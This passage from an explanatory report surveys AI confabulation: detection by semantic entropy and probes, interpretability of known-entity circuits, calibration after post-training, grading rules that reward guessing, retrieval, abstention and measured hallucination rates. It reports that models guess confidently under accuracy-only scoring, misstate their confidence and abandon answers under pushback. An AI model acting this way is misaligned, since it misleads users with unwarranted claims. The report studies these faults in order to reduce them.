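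OATML tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, including trivia, biology and simple mathematical problems. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wordings, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's activations. An AUROC of 0.790 still means that, in about one in five random pairings of a right and a wrong answer, the method rates the wrong one as at least as reliable.

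Some of the false alarms come from how the method groups answers by meaning. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. Entropy can also be high when the model isn't missing any knowledge. If a model is asked ten times for a number below 100 that is not prime, its answers will vary, although they may all be right. Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more information could remove, from variation that belongs to the question itself, but semantic entropy does not separate the two.

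Missed errors are a more serious weakness, and they occur because the formula does not account for whether answers are true. If nine of ten answers about the cancer drug sotorasib gave the same wrong target and one gave the right one, the entropy would be 0.33, the same as if nine were right and one wrong. If a model gives the same false answer 99 per cent of the time, all ten samples will agree in about 90 per cent of runs, and the entropy in those runs will be zero.

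A model can give the same wrong answer consistently when its training text repeated a misconception many times, or when a flaw in its reasoning leads to the same mistake on every attempt. Taking a thousand samples instead of ten would only give a more precise estimate of a distribution concentrated on the wrong answer. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) therefore treats semantic entropy as a function only of the model's own probabilities, and includes a "blindness test" for it. OATML's narrow definition of confabulation excludes consistent errors, so missing them isn't a failure of the method by that standard, but the user has still read a false statement.

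### Reading the activations

Generating ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate semantic entropy with less compute, while *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) removes the need for repeated answers. It trains small classifiers, called probes, to predict semantic entropy from a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its next token) in a single pass. Because a probe predicts entropy, even a perfect one would miss the errors that a model repeats consistently.

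A probe trained on answers marked right or wrong can in principle detect those errors too, but it may learn patterns peculiar to its training questions. OATML's classifier was trained this way and performed worse when the test questions came from a different collection.

A probe can also find information that the model does not use. For example, a probe can sometimes recover the correct digit of a sum that the model goes on to get wrong. To find out whether a signal affects the answer, researchers have to change the signal and see what the model then writes.

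### The known-entity circuit

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, which are patterns they could link to particular concepts, and traced how the features affect each other. A circuit is a set of connected features that together perform a computation.

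Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. Any question activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards saying that it lacks the information. A well-known name activates a competing group of "known entity" features, which suppress the first group. So when a user asks what sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers basketball. An unfamiliar name like "Michael Batkin" does not activate the known-entity features, so the "can't answer" features stay active and the model declines.

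The researchers then activated the "known answer" features artificially while asking about Batkin. The model said, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess.

The same thing can happen without interference. A name may be familiar enough to suppress the default even though the model has stored little else about the person. For example, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that other people wrote. Some of the known-entity features were weakly active, and when the researchers turned them down far enough, the model declined to name a paper. The circuit seems to respond to the name more than to the fact requested. If so, the model is more likely to make up answers about partly familiar people than about complete strangers.

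This account is incomplete. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts. The researchers had to push the features well beyond their usual levels to get clear effects, and turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan.

Evidence from another family of models makes the general picture more credible. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested Google's open Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active almost only on known items or almost only on unknown ones. One feature responded to unknown items of all four types, including misspelled names and altered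 titles such as "Turquoise Submarine" for the Beatles song.

When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2, the model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown items, and even one about a famous basketball player. When they removed that feature's direction from the weights, the model declined far less often. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Effects in a larger Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

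Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. Gemma recalls facts about a player using attention heads, components that copy information from one token to another, in this case from the player's name. Strengthening the "unknown" feature makes these heads attend less to the name, so it interferes with recall as well as with the decision to answer.

Both features were already present in the base model, before any chat training. Pretraining seems to produce a familiarity signal without being designed to, and post-training seems to connect that signal to declining to answer. The signal's connection to the model's direct reports of what it knows is much weaker. When asked whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown items, and strengthening the features changed this answer only slightly. In a related chat model, another feature, which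 is active on text about undisclosed or undetermined facts, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732, which is useful but far from reliable.

### What post-training does to calibration

Base models are better calibrated than their training objective would suggest. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 experiments, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion weights, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

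The explanation applies the earlier argument, that pretraining corrects miscalibration wherever the correction is easy, to the meanings of answers. A base model that is too confident in its most likely answer can learn to correct this only if it can already estimate, before writing the first word, how often it would give each answer, however worded.

That condition fails when a model works through a problem in steps, because the answer depends on reasoning the model has not yet written. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident when they reasoned in steps on school mathematics problems. The most common answer to a problem was almost always right, even though many attempts gave a different one.

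After post-training, the usual fault is overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than one that had also gone through preference optimization. This fits their theory, since preference optimization no longer rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data. Supervised fine-tuning can also harm calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports overconfidence on multiple-choice questions in several open models after instruction tuning, regardless of the training data used.

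Kadavath and colleagues found the problem in 2022 in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the probabilities, largely fixed it on three tests, because training had mostly exaggerated the differences between probabilities without scrambling them. The researchers warned that heavier reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) notes that the right-or-wrong rewards now standard for reasoning models worsen calibration.

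Post-training can also affect methods that depend on repeated sampling. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured how far models' outputs were from target distributions, on a scale from 0 (perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). Instruction tuning increased the average distance by 0.15 for Llama, 0.26 for Mistral and 0.34 for Qwen. The base models were not reliable samplers either, but further pretraining on code did not make Qwen worse, which suggests that instruction tuning caused the increase. If post-training narrows a model's outputs in this way, ten matching answers from it are weaker evidence of knowledge than ten from a base model.

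Rewording a question may reveal some of a model's hidden uncertainty. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrasing than the base version, which was already well calibrated on a single wording.

### Stated confidence in current models

Chatbot users normally see neither probabilities nor activations, so the simplest approach is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions and put them to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some questions required calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something no model could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

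The replies were graded by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. An answer given with 80 per cent confidence scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. The single human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105.

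Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25 per cent would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. This does not by itself show that they were miscalibrated, because the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A model that is right half the time and always states 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25. No calibrated model has an expected score above 0.25, so Flash-Lite's higher score does show miscalibration. On the unknowable questions, the better models were instead underconfident, often stating 25 per cent although their guesses were right more often than that.

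A model that does well on one test of confidence can be overconfident on another. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave current models 102 questions about charts and tables. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had tied for the best Brier score on ConfidenceBench, stated an average confidence of 97.8 per cent but was right 84.3 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Fable 5 were both right 97.1 per cent of the time, but GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was 97.9 per cent and Fable 5's was only 89.3 per cent.

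Sánchez also had models answer 41 questions, three times each, by searching a folder of financial documents that mixed the evidence with irrelevant files. Accuracy fell to between 67.5 and 80.5 per cent, and Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The exact figures are uncertain because the set is small and some of the conclusions depend on the automatic grader. Still, this task is closer to what people now use models for than a trivia quiz is.

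The mismatch arises partly because a model generates its stated confidence as text and need not base it on the signals that best track its errors. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion weights state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence does. The paper also cites Miao and Ungar's finding that calibration and stated confidence lie along unrelated directions in a model's activations. A model may therefore contain the better signal without using it to state its confidence.

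A model's confidence also depends on the conversation around an answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. *Certainty robustness* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to state higher confidence when it was right, but was extremely susceptible to a user who simply contradicted it. If a model states 90 per cent confidence in an answer and abandons it as soon as someone objects, that figure is hard to treat as a measure of what the model has learned.

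### Training a better signal

Developers can improve these signals. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* reduced calibration error by setting the target probability for the correct token slightly below 100 per cent during fine-tuning, with negligible effect on accuracy. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* addresses the weak point of semantic entropy. During reinforcement learning, it gives a right answer extra reward for agreeing with the model's other attempts, and a wrong answer extra reward for disagreeing with them. If this works as intended, wrong answers will vary more between attempts, making disagreement a better warning of error.

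It can work directly only on questions for which the developers already have the answers. On other questions, a model might still repeat a falsehood with the same steady probabilities and familiar name that accompany a truth. Current models do have some information about their own ignorance, enough to rank answers by risk and decide which to check first. But they cannot guarantee that any single answer is correct, because every signal described here comes from the same training that may have produced the error. Ruling out that error requires outside evidence, such as a document or a calculation that someone can check.

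## What reduces confabulation, and how far has it fallen?

After pretraining, a model makes up one-off facts. Post-training could correct much of this by teaching the model to answer "I don't know", but so far it has done so only in part. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade their models. Most tests give a mark for a right answer and nothing for any other reply, so a model that guesses when uncertain scores higher than an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know".

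### Why guessing pays

Suppose a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, while abstaining earns 0. The number of plausible answers is finite and one of them is right, so at least one must have a probability above zero. The best guess therefore always has a higher expected score than abstaining. On 365 questions about birthdays that the training text never mentioned, a model that always names a date can expect to score about 1 and make about 364 false statements. A model that always abstains makes no false statements but scores 0.

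This pressure exists even if nobody trains a model on the test. Developers use test scores to choose between data sets, architectures and training methods, and a method that makes a model abstain more will usually mean it gets fewer answers right by luck.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks in June 2025 and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". Eight of the ten came from two leaderboards, Stanford's HELM Capabilities and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The others were SWE-bench, which consists of real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. On SWE-bench, for example, a faulty patch and an admission of uncertainty both score zero.

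The exception is WildBench, in which a language model marks replies to real user requests out of ten. Even there, a reply that does not help the user solve the problem may get 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply containing factual errors gets 5 or 6. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but a model that got every answer wrong would have a calibration error of zero if it stated 0 per cent confidence each time.

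The effect on rankings is clear on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, because it declined to answer the remaining 63.2 per cent. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, despite giving nearly four times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only right answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8 per cent, slightly ahead of o4-mini's 20.2, so the two models could answer about the same number of questions correctly. The change also indicates how well GPT-5-mini had chosen when to abstain. By subtraction, the share of questions it attempted rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by only about 6. Roughly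 9 per cent of the extra guesses were therefore right, compared with 43 per cent of the answers it had given without the instruction.

### Stating the price of an error

The traditional remedy, familiar from school exams, is to deduct marks for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, then a model with probability p of being right expects to earn

p − L(1 − p)

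from answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 3 the threshold is 3/4. A model that is 80 per cent sure should answer, since it expects 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 marks, but one that is 60 per cent sure expects 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 and should abstain. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50 per cent and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90 per cent. With no penalty the threshold is zero, which is ordinary accuracy.

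No single value of L suits every use, because a made-up weight limit for a lift could kill someone, while a made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm. If a test hides the penalty, a model may lose marks for being too cautious or not cautious enough. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. The rule can also reward abstaining instead of penalising errors. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.75, the best policy is the same as with L = 3.

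They tested the idea on SimpleQA with four models that were at or near the frontier in February 2026. Their example of a method that reduces confabulation was a simple consistency check. The model answers a question twice, independently, and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows the results when the prompt did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are derived here from the published scores with and without a penalty of 1, so they are accurate only to about a percentage point.

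| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check looks worthwhile for most purposes. GPT-5's right answers fell by 7 points and its wrong answers by about 30. But a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models.

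Once the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check raised every model's score at every penalty tested. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 went from 0.18 to 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.17. The check also appeared to raise scores slightly when the stated penalty was zero, but that condition tested a different technique. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so the model instead picked the better of its two sampled answers. This result supports the weaker claim that a developer who knows the rule can always put a second sample to good use.

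Even without the check, mentioning the penalty in the prompt raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 at a penalty of 1. At penalties of 3 and 9, though, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. They generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

Like semantic entropy, the check misses errors the model makes consistently, which presumably account for many of the remaining wrong answers. It also needs three model calls instead of one.

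It is harder to say how much of today's confabulation comes from grading. The experiment shows which scoring rules would favour a remedy, but not that the usual rules caused these models to guess. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that behaves well when told the scoring rule might still guess in ordinary conversation. I think the argument is still strong enough to act on as an explanation of why developers have been slow to adopt methods that already work.

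Some graders have begun to penalise confabulation. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a widely followed index of model ability. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, 10 per cent of the index now depends on accuracy in a test of factual recall and another 5 per cent on not confabulating in the same test. The company's version of a legal benchmark gives no credit for any piece of work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. A model therefore gains nothing by padding a memo with invented detail, but it may still gain by guessing at a detail the memo must contain, since leaving it out would also fail the task.

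### Looking things up

Retrieval addresses missing knowledge directly. Software searches the web or a collection of documents, using the user's question or a query the model writes, and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. The model then continues from text that contains the fact, so it can give a birthday that appeared in its training data only once, in an obituary, or never.

This works very well when the answer is short and easy to find. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search reaches 95.1 per cent on SimpleQA, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-5 under default settings in the experiment above. About 3 per cent of SimpleQA's reference answers are probably wrong, so there is little room for improvement.

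*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests longer answers, using 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and generates two follow-up questions, and the model under test has to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge extracts individual claims, searches for the cited sources and checks the claims against the full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source does not exist or does not support it. For programming, the judge instead checks for invented packages, functions and arguments, and a single invention fails the whole response.

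With search, Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate across the four subjects fell from 60.0 to 30.2 per cent, and the rate for GPT-5.2 with reasoning fell from 53.8 to 38.2 per cent. GPT-5.2's rate on programming halved, from 32.2 to 15.8 per cent. But rates rose in two of the eight comparisons by model and subject. Opus 4.5 rose from 25.7 to 29.0 per cent on programming, and GPT-5.2 rose from 33.5 to 35.6 per cent on law. These increases are weak evidence that search does harm. Each programming figure is based on 600 responses and each legal figure on at most 1,500 claims, and by a rough calculation, gaps of this size would occur by chance in about one comparison in five even if search made no difference.

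The errors that remain are mostly claims that go beyond what the cited source supports. On research questions, search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent, but 29.5 per cent of its claims still went beyond the source. For GPT-5.2 that figure was 51.6 per cent. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". SimpleQA's designers required answers that would not change over time, but the citation itself is correct, so checking only that the paper exists would not reveal the error.

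Part of this is a limitation of the tools. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results, so the models often described papers they had not read. The judge is also imperfect. On a sample of just over 120 claims, its verdicts on content matched the human consensus 87.9 per cent of the time, while two human annotators agreed with each other 92.5 per cent of the time.

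Search also depends on what the model already knows, because the model has to choose the query. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a programmer's question about "MCP", which plainly refers to the Model Context Protocol. A model that searches for "Multi Client Persistence" has confabulated before reading any results, and the results may well make the mistake look better supported.

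### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train a model to decline questions it is likely to get wrong. They can sample several answers to each of many questions, find the questions the model usually gets wrong, and fine-tune it to decline those. They can also build the error penalty into reinforcement learning, so that a wrong answer scores lower than an abstention. Both methods rely on the internal signals of familiarity and uncertainty that pretraining already produces.

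GPT-5-mini, a more cautious model than o4-mini, had about as much knowledge but made roughly a quarter of the errors. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. GPT-5-mini's caution also led it to withhold some answers it would have got right.

Models abstain most reliably when the subject is entirely unfamiliar. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and research papers and some about real but obscure ones, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries. The questions used the same templates, so only the kind of item differed. Models often abstained on the invented items but made things up more often about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure titles appear in the training text just enough to encourage a guess, whereas invented titles don't appear at all. This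 fits the known-entity circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a half-familiar name can suppress the default refusal. A test made up only of invented items will therefore understate how often a model confabulates.

Later training can undo some of the benefit. Fan and colleagues cite earlier findings that reinforcement learning can make models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions, and that fine-tuning on human-written answers can reduce accuracy when those answers contain facts the model had not learned.

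### Reasoning before answering

Writing out intermediate steps can correct a miscount of letters, as it did for DeepSeek-R1. It can also help a model recall related facts, detect a contradiction or recognize that it lacks relevant information, but it cannot supply a missing fact.

On HalluHard, reasoning reduced confabulation in some models but not others. Turning it on lowered GPT-5's average rate from 71.8 to 64.8 per cent and GPT-5.2's from 58.8 to 53.8. DeepSeek's rates were similar, at 76.8 per cent for the reasoning version and 75.8 for the non-reasoning version. Increasing the reasoning effort did not reliably lower the rate. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4 per cent with no reasoning, 28.8 with low effort, 33.5 with medium and 25.7 with high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7 and 46.2 per cent at every setting.

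One likely reason is that models with more time to reason write longer and more detailed answers. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 cited 647 different sources with no reasoning and 920 at high effort. Every added detail could be wrong, so an answer can contain more false claims even when a smaller share of its claims is false.

Reasoning seems to affect abstention differently in different models. In the experiment with obscure items, GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning than without, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less. How a developer trains a model to reason probably matters more than whether the model reasons.

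### Calculators and proof checkers

For some tasks, a model can pass the error-prone step to a program that computes the answer. To use a calculator, the model writes a request such as 47 + 38 in a format that the surrounding software recognizes. The software works out the sum and inserts 85 into the text, and the model continues from there. The addition is then as reliable as the calculator. The model can still fail to use the calculator, enter the wrong numbers or miscopy the result. If it asks for a sum when a word problem calls for subtraction, the calculator will add correctly but the result won't solve the problem.

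Running code offers a similar check. Fan and colleagues describe invented functions such as "read_jsonl" in the Python library pandas. A reader might not notice the mistake, but a model that can run its own code gets an error message when that line runs. An error that does not stop the program, such as a wrong formula, can still get through.

Proof checkers give the strongest guarantee. The model writes a mathematical statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules. The checker accepts a proof that 47 + 38 = 85 and rejects any attempt to prove that the sum is 75, however fluent the accompanying explanation. A model can therefore guess repeatedly, because the checker rejects every invalid proof. The checker can't establish that the formal statement means what the user intended, so a person still has to read the statement,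 though not necessarily the proof. It also can't verify most of the facts people ask about, such as a stranger's birthday, which a formal system contains only if someone has entered it as an assumption.

### Current rates

The best recent figures for recall from memory come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software, which models answer without tools. It reports two measures of reliability:

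hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all answers that were not right

net score = percentage right − percentage wrong

Answers that were not right include partial answers and abstentions as well as wrong answers. The hallucination rate therefore describes what a model does when it fails to answer correctly, not the chance that a given answer is false.

Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, leads on both accuracy (79 per cent) and net score (67). The difference between those figures means that about 12 per cent of its answers were wrong. That is about 57 per cent of the 21 per cent it did not get right, which is its hallucination rate. The model lacks the right answer less often than other models do, but when it lacks one, it still gives a wrong answer more often than not.

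Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, has the lowest hallucination rate, about 4 per cent. At most 4 per cent of its answers can have been wrong, a third of Fable 5.2's share. But its net score fell below the top three, the lowest of which was 64, so it got no more than about two-thirds of the questions right. Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalised. With a penalty of 9 per error, Fable 5.2's answers would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, which is worse than answering nothing, although it might have answered fewer questions if the prompt had stated that penalty.

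A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8 per cent, and a program that always replied "I don't know" would score zero. The rate can also rise when a model gets more answers right. If Fable 5.2 turned one percentage point of its abstentions into right answers, it would give the same number of wrong answers, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57 to 60 per cent because the denominator would shrink. Under the weights in Artificial Analysis's main index, the higher rate would lower Fable 5.2's score by slightly more than the gain in accuracy would raise it.

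### How much has changed

Scores on the original version of the test give some idea of the trend. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. All but three models were then wrong more often than right, and the best net score was 4.8. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed a best net score of 33. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2 per cent and a hallucination rate of 72.6 per cent, which gives a net score of about 43.

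Much of that improvement came from models answering more questions correctly, and less from models declining to answer when they didn't have the answer. Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6 per cent, and the two changes cancelled out in the net score. GPT-5.5 is a more extreme case. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that it had the highest accuracy of any model at its release, 57 per cent, and a hallucination rate of 86 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7's rate was 36 per cent. The published scores imply that GPT-5.5 got about 37 per cent of all questions wrong and Opus 4.7 about 20 per cent, although Opus 4.7 also got fewer right. Companies under similar competitive pressure have evidently made different choices about guessing, so the usual grading doesn't force any of them to build a model that guesses.

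Fable 5.2's net score of 67 can't be compared directly with these earlier figures because it comes from version 1.1, which uses different questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on the new version. Fable 5.2 is therefore probably a real improvement on Fable 5.1, but the two scores don't show how large the improvement is. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) also changed the model that does some of its grading, though this moved most models' scores on the overall index by less than a point.

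Comparisons between different tests are much less safe, partly because the tests use different denominators. GPT-5-mini's answers on SimpleQA, for example, give three error rates. It was wrong on 21 per cent of all questions, 57 per cent of those it attempted, and 25 per cent of those it did not answer correctly, which is the AA-Omniscience measure. HalluHard divides by the number of claims checked, except in programming, where it divides by the number of responses. It also counts a true claim as a hallucination if the cited source does not support it, whereas AA-Omniscience does not require sources.

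The choice of questions matters at least as much. For HalluHard, Fan and colleagues picked subjects where detailed, obscure knowledge is common and errors have serious consequences. They also let conversations run for three turns, and between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in a model's first reply turned up again in later ones. On LongFact, an older test of long answers about well-documented topics, models in the GPT-5 family have a hallucination rate of around 1 per cent without web search, but GPT-5's rate on HalluHard is 71.8 per cent. A confabulation rate is always specific to a set of questions and a way of counting, so neither figure applies to GPT-5 in general.

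Comparisons within a single test are more informative. On HalluHard, the confabulation rate without reasoning or search fell from 71.8 per cent for GPT-5 to 58.8 per cent for GPT-5.2, and the drop was much larger on medical guidelines (92.8 to 72.7 per cent) than on law (52.8 to 46.4 per cent). Giving Opus 4.5 a search engine lowered its rate by more than twice as much as the move from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 did, though developers have since replaced all the models in the study.

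## Can confabulation be brought to zero?

Even the most cautious current models confabulate, and several papers argue that some confabulation is mathematically unavoidable. Yet it is easy to write a program that never confabulates. Both claims can be true because the papers differ on what counts as a hallucination and whether a model may decline to answer.

### A truth built to defeat every model

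In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define a language model as any computer program that takes a text and always returns another. They replace the real world with a function f that gives exactly one correct output for every input. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

Their proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Number the models 0, 1, 2 and so on, with each stage of a model's training as a separate entry, and number the possible questions the same way. With yes-or-no questions, the start of the list might look like this:

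| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

The bottom row reverses each answer on the diagonal. Model 0 is wrong about question 0, model 1 about question 1, and so on, so no model is right about everything. The list can be infinite, as long as a program can generate it. It can include every model whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and Xu and colleagues place all existing language models in that class.

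One error per model would hardly matter, so the paper extends the argument to infinitely many. If answers can be any text, one can choose a correct answer to question 5 that differs from the answers of models 0 to 5, because six answers cannot use up all possible texts. Following the same rule for every question makes model 5 wrong about question 5 and every later question. Applying the argument to a list of just one model and its training stages shows that, for any model, there is some f on which it errs infinitely often.

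This construction starts with a list of models and then defines the truth, f, so that it contradicts every one of them. The proof therefore shows that any given model would fail in some possible world, which is much weaker than showing that it must fail in ours. No model on the list can compute f, since it would have to disagree with itself. This limit on what these models can compute has little to do with errors about birthdays missing from the training data.

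Some ordinary tasks exceed that limit. A two-letter alphabet has 2ⁿ strings of length n, so a list of all the 50-letter strings would have about a million billion entries. A model can't write that list in a reasonable time, but it can avoid a false answer by saying so.

Under the formal definition, however, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever f gives a different output. In their discussion, Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They maintain only that if a model answers a question from outside its training data, the answer is wrong in some possible world. This is true even of answers that are right in the actual world. They also concede that their theorem for individual models does not apply to a model with a search engine or a calculator, because such a model gets information about f from outside its training examples.

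### Infinitely many errors that users almost never meet

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument but dispute its practical importance. They use a looser definition, in which each question has a set of acceptable answers and a model hallucinates only if its output falls outside that set. They still prove a stronger version of the negative result, in which a single choice of acceptable answers makes every computable model err on infinitely many questions.

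They then consider how often users would ask those questions. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after the twentieth makes infinitely many errors, but a user would encounter one only about once in a million questions.

Suzuki and colleagues' main theorem is that some training method can push the probability of error below any chosen level, whatever the acceptable answers are. The theorem assumes that there is enough training data, that all of it is correct, and that users' questions come from the same source as the training questions.

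The proof uses rote memorization. A program stores every training question with its answer, and returns an empty text for any other question. Very long questions are rare and there are only finitely many short ones, so with enough data the program will have stored nearly everything that users ask. But the formula in the proof requires more than 10²⁵ examples for questions of up to 17 characters, about the length of "What is language?", in an alphabet of 27 symbols. The pretraining text for the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 had only about 6 × 10¹² tokens. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is huge. They offer the theorem to show that diagonal arguments cannot explain the errors people actually see, and it does show this.

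The memorizing program stores only acceptable answers, so it errs only by returning an empty text. Since an empty text is not a false statement, the program never confabulates, however little data it has. It needs the 10²⁵ examples only so that it can give answers instead of empty texts.

### Cases unlike any seen before

The guarantee that errors become rare assumes that future questions will resemble past ones. Bowen Xu (a different Xu from the lead author of the diagonal argument) rejects that assumption in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025). An AI system exploring an unfamiliar planet, for example, could not assume that conditions there match those on Earth.

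Bowen Xu separates two kinds of hallucination. In false memorization, a model contradicts something in its training data, and developers can in principle correct this because the data are finite. In false generalization, a model extends a pattern to a new case where it does not hold. Bertrand Russell's example was a turkey that is fed at the same time every day and so expects to be fed on the day it is slaughtered. Nothing in the turkey's experience could have ruled out the mistake. Similarly, the "no free lunch" theorem of machine learning shows that without some assumption about the new cases, there is no basis for calling one way of generalizing better than another. A second model trained to catch the errors would not solve the problem, because it would have to generalize too.

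Unlike the diagonal argument's lead author, Bowen Xu thinks "I don't know" should not simply count as a wrong answer. The objection to that answer is that a system that always gives it no longer generalizes and has become a database. A system told that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2.

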